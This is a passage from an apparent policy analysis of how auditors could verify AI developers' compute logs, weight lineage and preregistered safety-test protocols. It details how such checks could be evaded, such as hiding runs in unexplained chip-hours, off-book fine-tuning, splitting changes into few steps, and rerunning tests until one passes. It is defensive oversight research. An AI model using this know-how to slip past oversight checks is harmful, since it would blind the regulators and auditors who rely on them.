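- p is the chance of catching the run that the inspectors want.
- H is the size of the run in operations, and a is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day. H / a is therefore the run's size in chip-days. Dividing by T, the run's length in days, gives the number of chips it needs, and dividing by C, the number of chips the developer owns, gives their share of the total.
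- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, so 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period.

Multiplying that share by the chance of a snapshot gives the probability q that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, and setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms in the formula. The last term, Tm / T, spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

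Shavit's table of results assumes H100 chips working at their full theoretical rate, one snapshot every ten days on average, and a 90% chance of detection. For a developer with 100,000 chips, these are two of the entries, which correspond to runs spread over a year and inspections every 30 days:

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for a year | Chance that one inspection finds evidence | Inspections a year |
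|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 0.3% | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 3.8% | 60 |

One inspector could cover even the harder case, since Shavit expects each to manage at least 1,000 chips a year. The task is also easier in practice, because chips run below the full theoretical rate assumed here. At 40% utilisation, the smaller run would occupy about 785 chips, and 308 inspections would be enough.

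By the same formula, it would take 35 inspections in the quarter to have a 90% chance of catching a run that used Developer A's whole residual. The number is low because such a run would involve 6.5% of the chips.

Shavit's original formula is for a rule that forbids runs above a certain size, H. A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation of that rule, because the developer might have stopped before reaching H, so the formula only guarantees detection of runs that reach 2H. A rule that requires developers to log their runs avoids this limitation, because any snapshot that matches no logged run is a discrepancy, even if it comes from the first day.

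The larger difficulty is that an auditor can't use this design today, because parts of it don't exist yet. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. There is also no proven way to check a transcript. Researchers have found ways to fake the transcripts used in earlier schemes, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. The inspection numbers are still good evidence that sampling would take little effort if these problems were solved.

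### Network taps and recomputation

Later proposals try to avoid waiting for new chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies mainly on network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines. Cankaya has in mind a treaty between rival states that don't trust each other's chips:

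1. The taps record the traffic inside the data centre and compute hashes of it.
2. The inspecting side receives only the signed hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching data into a sealed facility.
4. Computers in the facility repeat the work that supposedly produced the traffic and compare the results.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the facility.

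Network taps are useful to an auditor of logs because their record originates outside the developer's control. A developer can leave a run out of its own log, but if the taps cover the cables the run uses, the developer would also have to explain traffic that matches no log entry.

The taps' coverage is less certain. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres, in principle with off-the-shelf parts, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. But Baker and colleagues think taps on every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips, while taps placed further out would capture only part of the traffic. The two views are partly compatible, because a run on thousands of chips has to send data between servers, where a tap is easier to fit, and a job that stays inside one server is usually too small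 to worry an auditor. Encrypted traffic is useless to the auditor unless the developer shares the key.

Cankaya also expects that totals, such as the number of operations spent on training, won't be enough to detect covert development. That seems right for the treaty in the draft, where one worry is that a state will secretly use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Checking whether a run has an entry in a log is a narrower task, and subtracting the logged total from the overall total can help with it. But this method relies on the log's own figures, so a developer could hide a run by exaggerating the size of an honest one.

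Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. In their framework, an inspector must check that the declared uses of chips are accurate, that they comply with the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They describe six largely independent layers of verification that could each cover all four checks: security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They warn that developers could probably get around the first three until much more research is done.

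For the sensor layer, they give three ways to test whether a logged job really accounts for its chips. One works from the model's size and the amount of training data, which together determine how many operations the training needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (theoretical operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose Developer A logs a run of 30 million chip-hours (again, an invented figure), and its model and data imply 3 × 10^25 operations. At 50% utilisation, that work should have taken about 16.7 million chip-hours. The other 13.3 million chip-hours in the entry are unexplained, and they amount to almost as much as the whole residual.

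A developer that trained honestly at 28% utilisation would have the same entry, and that utilisation would not be unusual. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800 chips, which have slower connections than the H100. So the auditor can't treat the 13.3 million as evidence of a hidden run, but can ask the developer to repeat a short stretch of the training on the same machines and time it.

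The second method estimates the operations performed from power readings and limits how much repeated calculation the developer may claim. The third compares the chips' pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern the declared job should produce. A developer could still pad its claims, for instance by reporting the same work twice or submitting code that includes useless calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs, examining the code and repeating some intermediate steps. They consider useless calculations the hardest kind of padding to detect.

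### Experiments use most of the computing

Most of the computing used for research and development goes to things other than big training runs. This makes a hidden run much harder to spot than it would be if a developer did one big training run a year and little else.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on computing for inference (running finished models for users). According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released took only 9.6% of the research and development money. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that it never released. The share spent on final runs was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

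The OpenAI figures are uncertain because they come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Denain and Wu also caution that spending isn't proportional to the number of operations, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. That matters less here because companies rent chips by the hour, so spending is a fairly good guide to chip-hours, which the auditor is counting.

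If Developer A resembled OpenAI, its final training run would have used about 11.5 million of the 120 million chip-hours it logged for training. An auditor would find that the residual of 14 million chip-hours is only 6.5% of the company's total capacity, but it could include a second training run of that size.

The other 108 million chip-hours are also a problem, because a developer could log a secret model as a series of dull experiments. But at most 555 jobs of 216,000 chip-hours or more can fit into 120 million, so an auditor could feasibly review all the large jobs and a random sample of the rest. To stop a developer from splitting one long run into many small ones, the rule should require every job to start from either freshly randomised weights or a checkpoint already in the log. Shavit proposes a stricter version, in which every run must start from random weights that an inspector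 can reproduce. That would be impractical for a developer that constantly builds on its earlier models.

### Reinforcement learning looks like customer use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the chip time goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers. Developer A could therefore log some of this training as customer use. The electricity check wouldn't reveal this, since the chips would be busy either way.

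If Developer A overstated its customer use by 10%, it would gain 6 million chip-hours. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible for this kind of training, those hours would yield only about 2 × 10^24 operations, well below both legal thresholds. But the thresholds are a poor guide to what such a run could achieve, because a small amount of this training can make a big difference to what a model can do. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much computing as the underlying model.

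An auditor could use some differences between serving customers and reinforcement learning to tell them apart. A company normally serves customers with the same weights for days or weeks, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing them. If a chip could take snapshots of its weights, two taken a day apart should show which it was doing. Answers to customers also leave the data centre, while practice attempts go back to the machines that update the weights, and network taps could pick up that traffic. Without either tool, the auditor can at least compare the chip hours logged as serving customers with the number of requests the company answered multiplied by the chip time a typical answer takes.

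Checking a transcript of reinforcement learning is harder than checking one of ordinary training, because the model generates its own training data as it goes and the developer can't fix the data in advance. Shavit says it isn't obvious how to extend the method to such cases. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies build their best models.

### Chips outside the count

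The calculation starts from an inventory of chips, so it omits both the available hours and the work of any chip not on the list. Suppose Developer A rented 10,000 more accelerators for the quarter under another company's name. They would supply 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations, but the residual would still be 14 million chip-hours.

Better chip inventories are the main answer. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments track each new chip from the factory to its owner, enter its identity number in the directory under that owner's name, and update the entry whenever somebody resells it. This may be realistic for new chips because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world were precise enough to make them. It would do much less for older chips whose owners nobody recorded. Invoices from cloud companies can reveal rented chips, and the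 ownership test from the previous section determines whose log should include the work done on them.

Several companies could also each lend a small share of their chips to one secret run. Shavit suggests that inspectors counter this by treating all owners' chips as a single pool. For the run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, a pool of 10 million chips would need about 77,200 inspections a year instead of 771. An auditor of a single developer could not do that, so a regulator would have to organise it.

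### The smallest run that stays invisible

How small a hidden run has to be depends on how much unexplained time the auditor tolerates. For Developer A, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the limits look like this:

| Unexplained share of capacity | Chip-hours in a quarter | Operations it could hold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 216,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, from 2020 (3.1 × 10^23) |
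| 1% | 2.16 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | PaLM, from 2022 (2.6 × 10^24) |
| 3.2% | 6.9 million | 10^25 | EU threshold |
| 6.5% | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 | Developer A's residual |
| 32% | 69 million | 10^26 | California threshold |

No source establishes how small a margin auditors could achieve in a real data centre. Baker and colleagues claim only that their methods could eventually verify work on thousands of chips over several months. If that means at least 2,000 chips for 60 days, the smallest such run would use 2.9 million chip-hours, or 1.3% of Developer A's capacity. With power meters alone, the margin would probably be several times wider, since a 7% error in the power figure was enough to hide the entire residual.

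Random inspections could work better if chips took snapshots. With 100 inspections a quarter, Developer A would have a 90% chance of being caught if it ran a secret job on 2.3% of its chips for the whole quarter. With 1,000 inspections, it would have the same chance of being caught if it used only 0.23% of its chips. Even then, a short run that trains an existing checkpoint a little further could easily go undetected.

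A drafter should therefore state the tolerance in chip-hours rather than as a percentage. For Developer A, an unexplained 1% could be enough for a training run about the size of PaLM's. For a company with a million accelerators, the same 1% would be 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for a run three times the European threshold.

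## Tracing every saved model from training to use

Subtracting logged chip time from total chip time works best for detecting large hidden runs. A developer can produce an unlogged model with far less compute by copying a checkpoint from a logged run, training the copy a little further and putting it to use without logging it. The log still contains a full history of the version that was tested and approved, which came from the same checkpoint.

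Suppose Developer A trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the unlogged copy gets another 1% of that. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the extra training takes

2 × 10^23 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 139,000 chip-hours.

A thousand accelerators could do this in six days. That is 0.06% of Developer A's computing for the quarter and 1% of its 14 million unexplained chip-hours, so no realistic count of total computing would reveal it. But a hidden model is of little use until somebody runs it, so the auditor can instead list the models that are running and trace each one back to its training.

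### Giving every model a recorded parent

A rule that makes this possible needs the same hash to appear at every stage of a model's life:

1. When a run saves a checkpoint, the training software hashes it and logs the hash, the run and the hash of the parent checkpoint.
2. When testers load a model, the test software hashes the weights again and writes the result into the test record.
3. The signed approval names that hash.
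4. Every system that runs models for customers or staff hashes the weights it loads and records when it loaded them.
5. The auditor collects all the hashes from step 4 and follows each one back, parent by parent, to freshly randomised weights or to the opening entry for a model the developer acquired.

A model fails this check if its hash is missing from the log or its chain of parent models is incomplete. It also fails if the log records tests of its parent but none of the model itself.

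The software has to compute the hash from the weights in memory. If an engineer copies the hash from a form, the record only shows which model the engineer believed was running. The rule should also specify how to compute the hash, because developers split a large model over many files, and saving the same weights in another format would change a hash of those files. Hashing the weight values in a fixed order gives the same result however the weights are saved.

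Small add-ons to a model need hashes too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that some methods of further training leave the original weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small, separate set of weights that works alongside them. A developer could therefore load the approved weights, with the approved hash, and attach an untested adapter.

Hashing adds little to training time if the developer does it only when saving a checkpoint anyway. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained with a hash at every step. Each hash took about six seconds, on top of roughly 22 seconds for the step itself. Hashing only every hundredth step, which is how often Gensyn saved the checkpoints it released, would have added less than 0.3% to training time.

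### Working through a mismatch

In this invented example, Developer A tests a checkpoint whose hash begins with 51b7 and approves it on day 58. On day 60, the service its customers use loads weights whose hash begins with 9c4e, and the log has no entry for those weights.

Developer A might say that it compressed the model for serving. Companies often store each weight with fewer digits so the model runs faster, and this changes the hash. The auditor can repeat the compression on 51b7 with the same tool and settings. If the result has the hash 9c4e, Developer A broke the rule by not logging the compression, but its customers are getting a compressed copy of the approved model. Compression can change behaviour slightly, so someone should still repeat a few of the tests.

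Some tools don't produce exactly the same file every time, so the auditor can compare the weights directly instead. Simple rounding to steps of size Δ moves a weight by at most Δ/2, so it wouldn't explain many weights moving further than that. More elaborate compression methods adjust the weights deliberately, so the auditor also needs the settings.

Developer A might instead say that testers found a problem, and that it then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. A developer should be free to do that. If the explanation is true, Developer A will have the training data and a record of the training job, and the auditor can rerun part of the job from 51b7. Even then, the log is missing a run, and the test results are for the parent model. Training meant to change one behaviour can change others, so the new version needs its own tests.

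Now suppose that neither explanation holds up. The auditor finds that 9c4e is much closer to 51b7 than to any other logged checkpoint, and that 1,000 accelerators worked for 139 hours on a job that the scheduler lists as a hardware check. Developer A can't produce the data or settings for that job. The finding could read:

> From day 60, Developer A served customers a model with hash 9c4e. No logged run produced it, and no test or approval refers to it. Its weights closely resemble those of model 51b7. Developer A has not explained a 139,000-chip-hour job that ran between days 51 and 57.

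This is enough to establish a breach if the rule treats a missing entry as one. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive or that the model was dangerous. Someone has to test 9c4e to find out whether it was dangerous, so the rule should require developers to keep the weights of every model they have used until the audit for that period closes.

### Testing whether the recorded parent is the real one

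A more careful developer would log 9c4e as the product of a harmless-sounding run and invent that run's training data. Every hash in the chain would then match. An auditor would have to rerun some of the training to catch this.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the spot checks that Shavit's design borrows, in which the auditor repeats only a few segments of training between neighbouring checkpoints. A segment passes if

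distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) < ε,

where ε allows for small differences between machines. If 5% of the segments were false, picking 45 at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

Jia and colleagues designed the scheme for disputes over who owns a model and for outsourced training. They assumed a cheat would want to use less computing than the original training took. Other researchers soon fooled the early versions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites work by Fang and colleagues that demonstrated "systemic vulnerabilities". Shavit points out that a developer is also a tougher opponent than a thief, because it knows the true history and may be willing to put more computing into faking another than the original run used.

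Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added checks that are cheap enough to apply to every segment. One relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, an advantage that fades as training continues. For a piece of data d and weights W, they measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d,

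where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts. If the record is honest, the average of M over a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the peak should be missing. Choi and colleagues also have the developer fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which makes it much harder to work backwards from a finished model to a plausible history.

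These checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing used by the original run, and they caught every attack then known in the proof-of-learning research. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are provably robust, and they accept that any check that uses little computing will almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. A more serious weakness for finding off-book training is that a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and still have trained on other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect such additions.

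### Newer ways to check a training history

Two systems from September 2026 would make it much harder to slip an undeclared stretch of training into a logged run.

Gensyn's system removes the need for ε. Repeating a training run normally gives slightly different weights because different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding after each addition means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Gensyn fixed the order of all additions, training data and exchanges between machines. Anyone can replay a single step of its run on an ordinary computer and should get the same weights down to the last bit, so any difference means the record is wrong.

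Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training that can be replayed exactly takes about five times as long as training on well-optimised standard software, and their throughput figures imply nearly seven times as long once the hash at every step is included. Even the lower figure would turn a final training run of 11.5 million chip-hours into one of 57.5 million, more than 25% of Developer A's capacity for the quarter. A rule could require exact replay only for training after the safety test. The 139,000 chip-hours in the earlier example would then become about 700,000, or 0.3% of that capacity, which seems manageable. But Gensyn used 48 chips for its run, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model of the size Developer A would build.

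Liu and Sharma rely on sampling. Their software adds a signed record to a chain at every training step, with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then replays a random 1% of the steps. If k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k,

or 63% for 100 false steps and more than 99.9% for 1,000. A developer could hardly hide a long stretch of extra training this way. If it packed the change into ten steps, though, it would escape about nine times out of ten.

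The fingerprint also links the record to the finished weights, and an off-book branch breaks that link. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a small model after an honest run without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered version they report. A compressed model would probably fail the check too, so the log would need to record compression separately. In their largest test, on a model with two billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

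This software runs on the developer's own machines, which should worry a regulator. Its practical version depends on the developer being unable to copy or imitate a deliberately scrambled program. That assumption may be fair for the academic leaderboard Liu and Sharma built, but I would not extend it to a company with thousands of engineers and physical control of the machines.

*OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that each training step makes to the weights, and accepts differences within a measured range of harmless variation. It treats exact replay as hard to deploy with fast training software, which is consistent with Gensyn's slowdown. A developer might also write code or data specifically to pass any method that reruns only part of the training, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

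Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace some of this recomputation. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that the weights behind a published cryptographic fingerprint produce a stated score on given texts. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation needed for such a proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The proof could confirm which model earned a score, but not what else the developer had trained it on. Proofs that cover every training step would establish more, but according to *OVIG*, they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

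### Checking the served model from outside

The serving system could report the approved hash while running other weights. An auditor can test for this by running the approved model separately, sending it and the serving system the same questions, and comparing their answers.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one differing answer doesn't prove that two models differ. The auditor needs many answers from each source and a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across kinds of alteration was 77%. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

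A difference of that kind might come from compression, a software fault or an entirely different model, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to inspect the serving records. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give four or five in a quarter even if nothing was wrong.

The auditor can check individual answers more closely if the developer reveals the random choices behind them, by running the approved model with the same input and the same choices. But *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct computation may not match exactly on different hardware, so the auditor must either reproduce the original chip's arithmetic or allow some tolerance. Too much tolerance could let a lightly retrained model through. Proofs that a particular output came from a particular model also exist, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes recent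 ones that cover a whole generated answer at once.

All these checks fail if the developer recognises the auditor's questions and sends them to the approved model. The auditor should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, or pick past answers at random from customers who agree to share them.

### When the tested version is not the released one

The model a developer tests can differ from the one it releases, even if the developer hides nothing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI commonly ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the final models it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially identical to the models it launched.

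OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders could not check. With a lineage log, an auditor could see how much training separated the two versions and what data that training used, then run both versions through the same tests.

The hash can't settle how much retesting a change deserves, since it changes completely whether a developer alters one weight or all of them. A workable rule would treat every new hash as a new version and scale the testing to the kind of change:

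| Change after the test | What to log | What to test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or conversion | Tool, settings, old and new hashes | A short comparison with the tested version |
| Further training, including safety training | The run, its data, old and new hashes | The dangerous abilities and safeguards the training could affect; everything once a set limit is reached |
| A new adapter, standing instructions, tools or filters | A hash of the whole package | Whatever the change could affect |

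The limit on further training should count all training since the last full test, so that a developer can't stay under it with a series of small updates. The amount of computing used is an imperfect measure, because a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability, so a marked rise in any score on the shorter tests should also trigger a full test.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For a safety test, one such assumption is that the served model has the same hash as the tested one. The result would then lapse as soon as the developer served different weights, unless the rule for that kind of change allowed it to carry over.

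Developers will object that this slows urgent repairs. If a released model starts helping people build weapons, the developer shouldn't have to wait weeks for a full test before fixing it. The rule could let the developer deploy a safety fix at once if it logs the change immediately and finishes the tests within a fixed number of days. An auditor should count how often the developer uses that exception.

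### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders can't query a model that only staff use, and that model may be more capable than anything the company sells. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm without appearing in a product.

"Use" here should mean any work beyond the model's own training and testing, including writing code for staff, running experiments, scoring other models' answers and producing training data. An unlogged model could pass on some of its abilities by writing millions of examples for a logged model to train on, without appearing in the logged model's chain of parents. The entry for a training run should therefore include the hash of any model that produced its data.

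To find unlisted internal models, the auditor can compare the hashes from internal serving systems with the log, then look for machines that answer requests from staff but report no hash. Storage records may show who copied a checkpoint and where it went. The auditor should also hash the weights in memory on a few randomly chosen servers, using software the developer doesn't control.

An employee can still evade this tracing by copying a checkpoint to machines outside the inventory. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and copying it doesn't change the weights. If only a handful of people use the copy, the auditor will probably learn of it only if one of them discloses it.

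## Committing to training plans and test protocols before a run

Tracing weights shows which model a developer tested, but not how many times it ran the test before logging a result. Suppose Developer A has a model that a safety test should flag. Results vary by chance, and the test clears such a model one time in five. Developer A runs the test ten times and logs a single clean result. Its chance of getting at least one is

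1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

With three tries the chance would be 49%, and with twenty, 99%. The entry is accurate, because the logged test took place on the right checkpoint and produced that score. Counting chip time is unlikely to reveal the unlogged tests either. If each test makes 100 attempts at 200 tasks, and each attempt keeps eight accelerators busy for three minutes, a test uses 8,000 chip-hours. Nine unlogged tests would use 72,000, about 0.5% of Developer A's unexplained chip time.

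A developer can run a test several times with different prompts or settings and keep the version with the most convenient score. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe the same problem among researchers who use language models to label data. They point out that the chosen result can look reproducible, since anyone who reruns that configuration may get similar answers.

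The remedy is for the developer to settle its plan before it knows the results, which scientists call preregistration. A logging rule can require this by making the developer submit a hash of the plan, called a commitment, before the run.

### How a commitment works

1. The developer writes the whole plan in a file.
2. It generates a long random value.
3. It hashes the two together: commitment = H(plan, random value).
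4. It lodges the hash with an outside party, which records the time and issues a number.
5. It carries out the run.
6. It gives the plan and the random value to the auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the lodged hash.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It is "binding" if the developer can't, in practice, find a different plan that produces the same hash. It is "hiding" if the hash reveals nothing to the outside party except that a plan exists.

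Without the random value, anyone could uncover a plan that is easy to guess. Suppose the plan is a standard form with 1,000 possible computing budgets, 90 start dates, 50 data mixtures and 20 pass marks. That makes 90 million possible plans. A competitor could hash them all on an ordinary computer within minutes and find the match. A 256-bit random value would leave 2^256 possibilities for each plan, far too many to try. The developer must keep the value, because nobody can check the plan without it. The rule should treat a lost value as a failure to produce the plan.

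*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a small demonstration for a different purpose, in which language models scored other models' answers. Some scores changed when the scoring model was told which model had written the answer. In the paper's protocol, the scoring model commits to its score before it is told this, then reveals the score and the random value, and a program on a shared ledger checks them against the commitment. A logging rule could use a regulator that issues dated receipts instead of a blockchain, as long as the developer can't persuade the regulator to change a date.

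### What a training plan must fix

In 2024, sixteen companies pledged to assess the risks of their most advanced models "before and during training", among other times. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose before a large run. The list includes the dates, the computing, the data, the expected abilities, the site, and the people who will test the model. A committed plan can use much of this list, but it has to be specific enough for an auditor to compare it with the log. Here is an invented plan for Developer A:

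| Item | Training plan 31 |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 billion random weights, generated from a stated seed |
| Data sources | Web text, books and code, 14 trillion tokens (word fragments) in total, with a hash for every file |
| Computing budget | 12,000 accelerators at one site for 40 days from day 8, or 11.5 million chip-hours |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 14 trillion tokens, or earlier if the loss on a fixed sample has not improved for three days |
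| Planned checkpoints | One every 12 hours, 80 in all |
| Test triggers | Short tests of dangerous abilities every 10 days; a full test of the last checkpoint, or sooner if any short score rises by 10 points |

As Belfield notes, the parts of such a plan should fit together. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 11.5 million chip-hours supply about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A common approximation puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

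6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25.

If the plan listed only half as much data, nearly 6 million chip-hours of the budget would have no declared purpose.

The planned number of checkpoints helps an auditor look for weights that the developer saved but didn't log. If the run went its full length and the log has 74 checkpoints, Developer A must account for the other six planned checkpoints. Test triggers stop the developer from postponing a test until a convenient moment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically plan tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Triggers make these plans specific by tying the tests to dates and scores.

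An auditor can also check whether the run followed the plan. Liu and Sharma's software replays randomly chosen training steps and compares them with the developer's declared procedure, which could be the one in the plan. Cankaya would go further by having developers commit to every checkpoint and its intermediate training data during the run, with at least one independent body receiving the hashes.

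### What a test protocol must fix

Developer A lodges this invented protocol before training starts:

| Item | Test protocol 32 |
|---|---|
| Model | The last checkpoint saved under training plan 31 |
| Tasks | 200 hacking tasks that an outside tester holds, with a hash of the set |
| Attempts | 100 per task |
| Prompts and tools | A command line with no internet access; a hash of the file containing all prompts and settings |
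| Scoring | A task counts as solved if the checking program accepts any attempt |
| Interrupted attempts | One rerun with the same settings; the test is void if more than 2% of attempts still fail to finish |
| Repeats | Three complete tests |
| Pass mark | Fewer than 40 tasks solved in every test |

The protocol gives a rule for selecting a checkpoint, because it can't contain the hash of one that doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues, who provide a template for registering experiments on language models, want that rule to be precise enough for an outsider to tell which model qualifies. They also ask for the exact prompts, a formula for the result, a way of handling invalid answers, and the rate of invalid answers at which the researcher will abandon a model. Handling invalid answers properly is particularly important in a test for dangerous abilities, because if crashed attempts count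 as failures, unreliable machines make the model look safer.

Running the test three times reduces the influence of luck. If the results are independent, an unsafe model that passes one test 20% of the time would pass all three only 0.8% of the time. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If one test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of the three will do so 14% of the time.

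*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to commit to their thresholds and decision rules in advance and to state which deviations they will allow. It also asks them to check the tasks and scoring code before the run, which should prevent some later amendments. Auditors need a decision rule too, and Zhao and colleagues advise them to agree on it with the audited party before examining any records, so that neither side can adjust it to suit the evidence.

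The developer should commit to the final weights before it sees the test data. Otherwise, as Luck and colleagues show, it could build a model that does well only on that data. The protocol can still be lodged early, because the developer can know the rules of the test from the start while the outside tester withholds the tasks until the developer has committed to the weights.

Software can then enforce the protocol during the test. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers put the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in one file before collecting data. Their program checked the model's identifier after each request and stopped if the identifier differed from the one they had specified.

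Special hardware could make such a check harder to fake. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from interfering. Before an evaluation starts, the processor computes and signs hashes of the model, prompt, scoring guide and software. An outside verifier compares these with the hashes that the grant agency lodged in a public log when it adopted the policy. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test that used similar hardware to hide a proprietary frontier model from the testers and the tasks from the model's developer. The researchers have not yet extended the method across many machines, which the largest models need. Cankaya would not rely on this hardware between rival governments, but an auditor of a single company could reasonably accept more risk.

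### Numbers, closure and amendments

Binding prevents a developer from changing one plan, but it could still lodge several and reveal the one that suits it. A logging rule therefore needs three more requirements:

- The outside party numbers each developer's commitments consecutively, so a missing number is obvious.
- By a set date, the developer closes every commitment with a result or an explained abandonment. It reveals the plan to the auditor in both cases.
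- The developer lodges each amendment as a dated commitment of its own, with the reason for the change, and leaves the original untouched.

Several researchers already follow rules like these. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), they allowed a rerun only if they logged the deviation first. One part of their experiment kept failing, so before the fifth attempt they recorded that they would stop if it failed again. It did, and they reported the result as missing. An auditor should hope to see abandoned runs explained this way, with the stopping rule written before the outcome was known.

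*Aegix Pulse* (2026) also capped the number of changes to the system under test and kept every failed attempt. After the researchers revealed the test data, they could not tune a later version on it and present the same data as independent evidence. Developer A should follow the same rule. If its model fails, it may retrain the model, but it should use new tasks for the next test.

These researchers set their own rules for small experiments, with no regulator to satisfy and no billion-dollar product at stake. Their work shows that the procedures are practical, but it provides little evidence of how well they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them.

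### Refusing large jobs that have no commitment

Large companies use a job scheduler, a program that decides which machines run which jobs. The rule can require the scheduler to reject any job above a certain size unless it includes the number of an open commitment. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* uses a small version of this check. The command that starts its experiments runs only if the protocol on file is byte-for-byte identical to the committed one.

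For Developer A, the check could work like this:

1. An engineer submits a job with a commitment number.
2. The scheduler asks the outside party whether that commitment is open.
3. It compares the hashes of the job's code, data and starting checkpoint with those in the plan.
4. It starts the job, logs the number and subtracts the chip-hours from the planned budget as the job uses them.
5. It stops the job when the budget runs out, unless the developer has lodged an amendment.

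An emergency override is reasonable if using it creates a log entry.

Developer A controls the scheduler, so it could disable the check or start jobs directly on the machines. To test whether the check has been disabled, the auditor can submit a large job with no number, and another with a closed number, on a day the developer doesn't know in advance. To find jobs that bypass the scheduler, the auditor has to compare its list with the chip time and electricity used in each building.

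### How a developer could empty the rule of meaning

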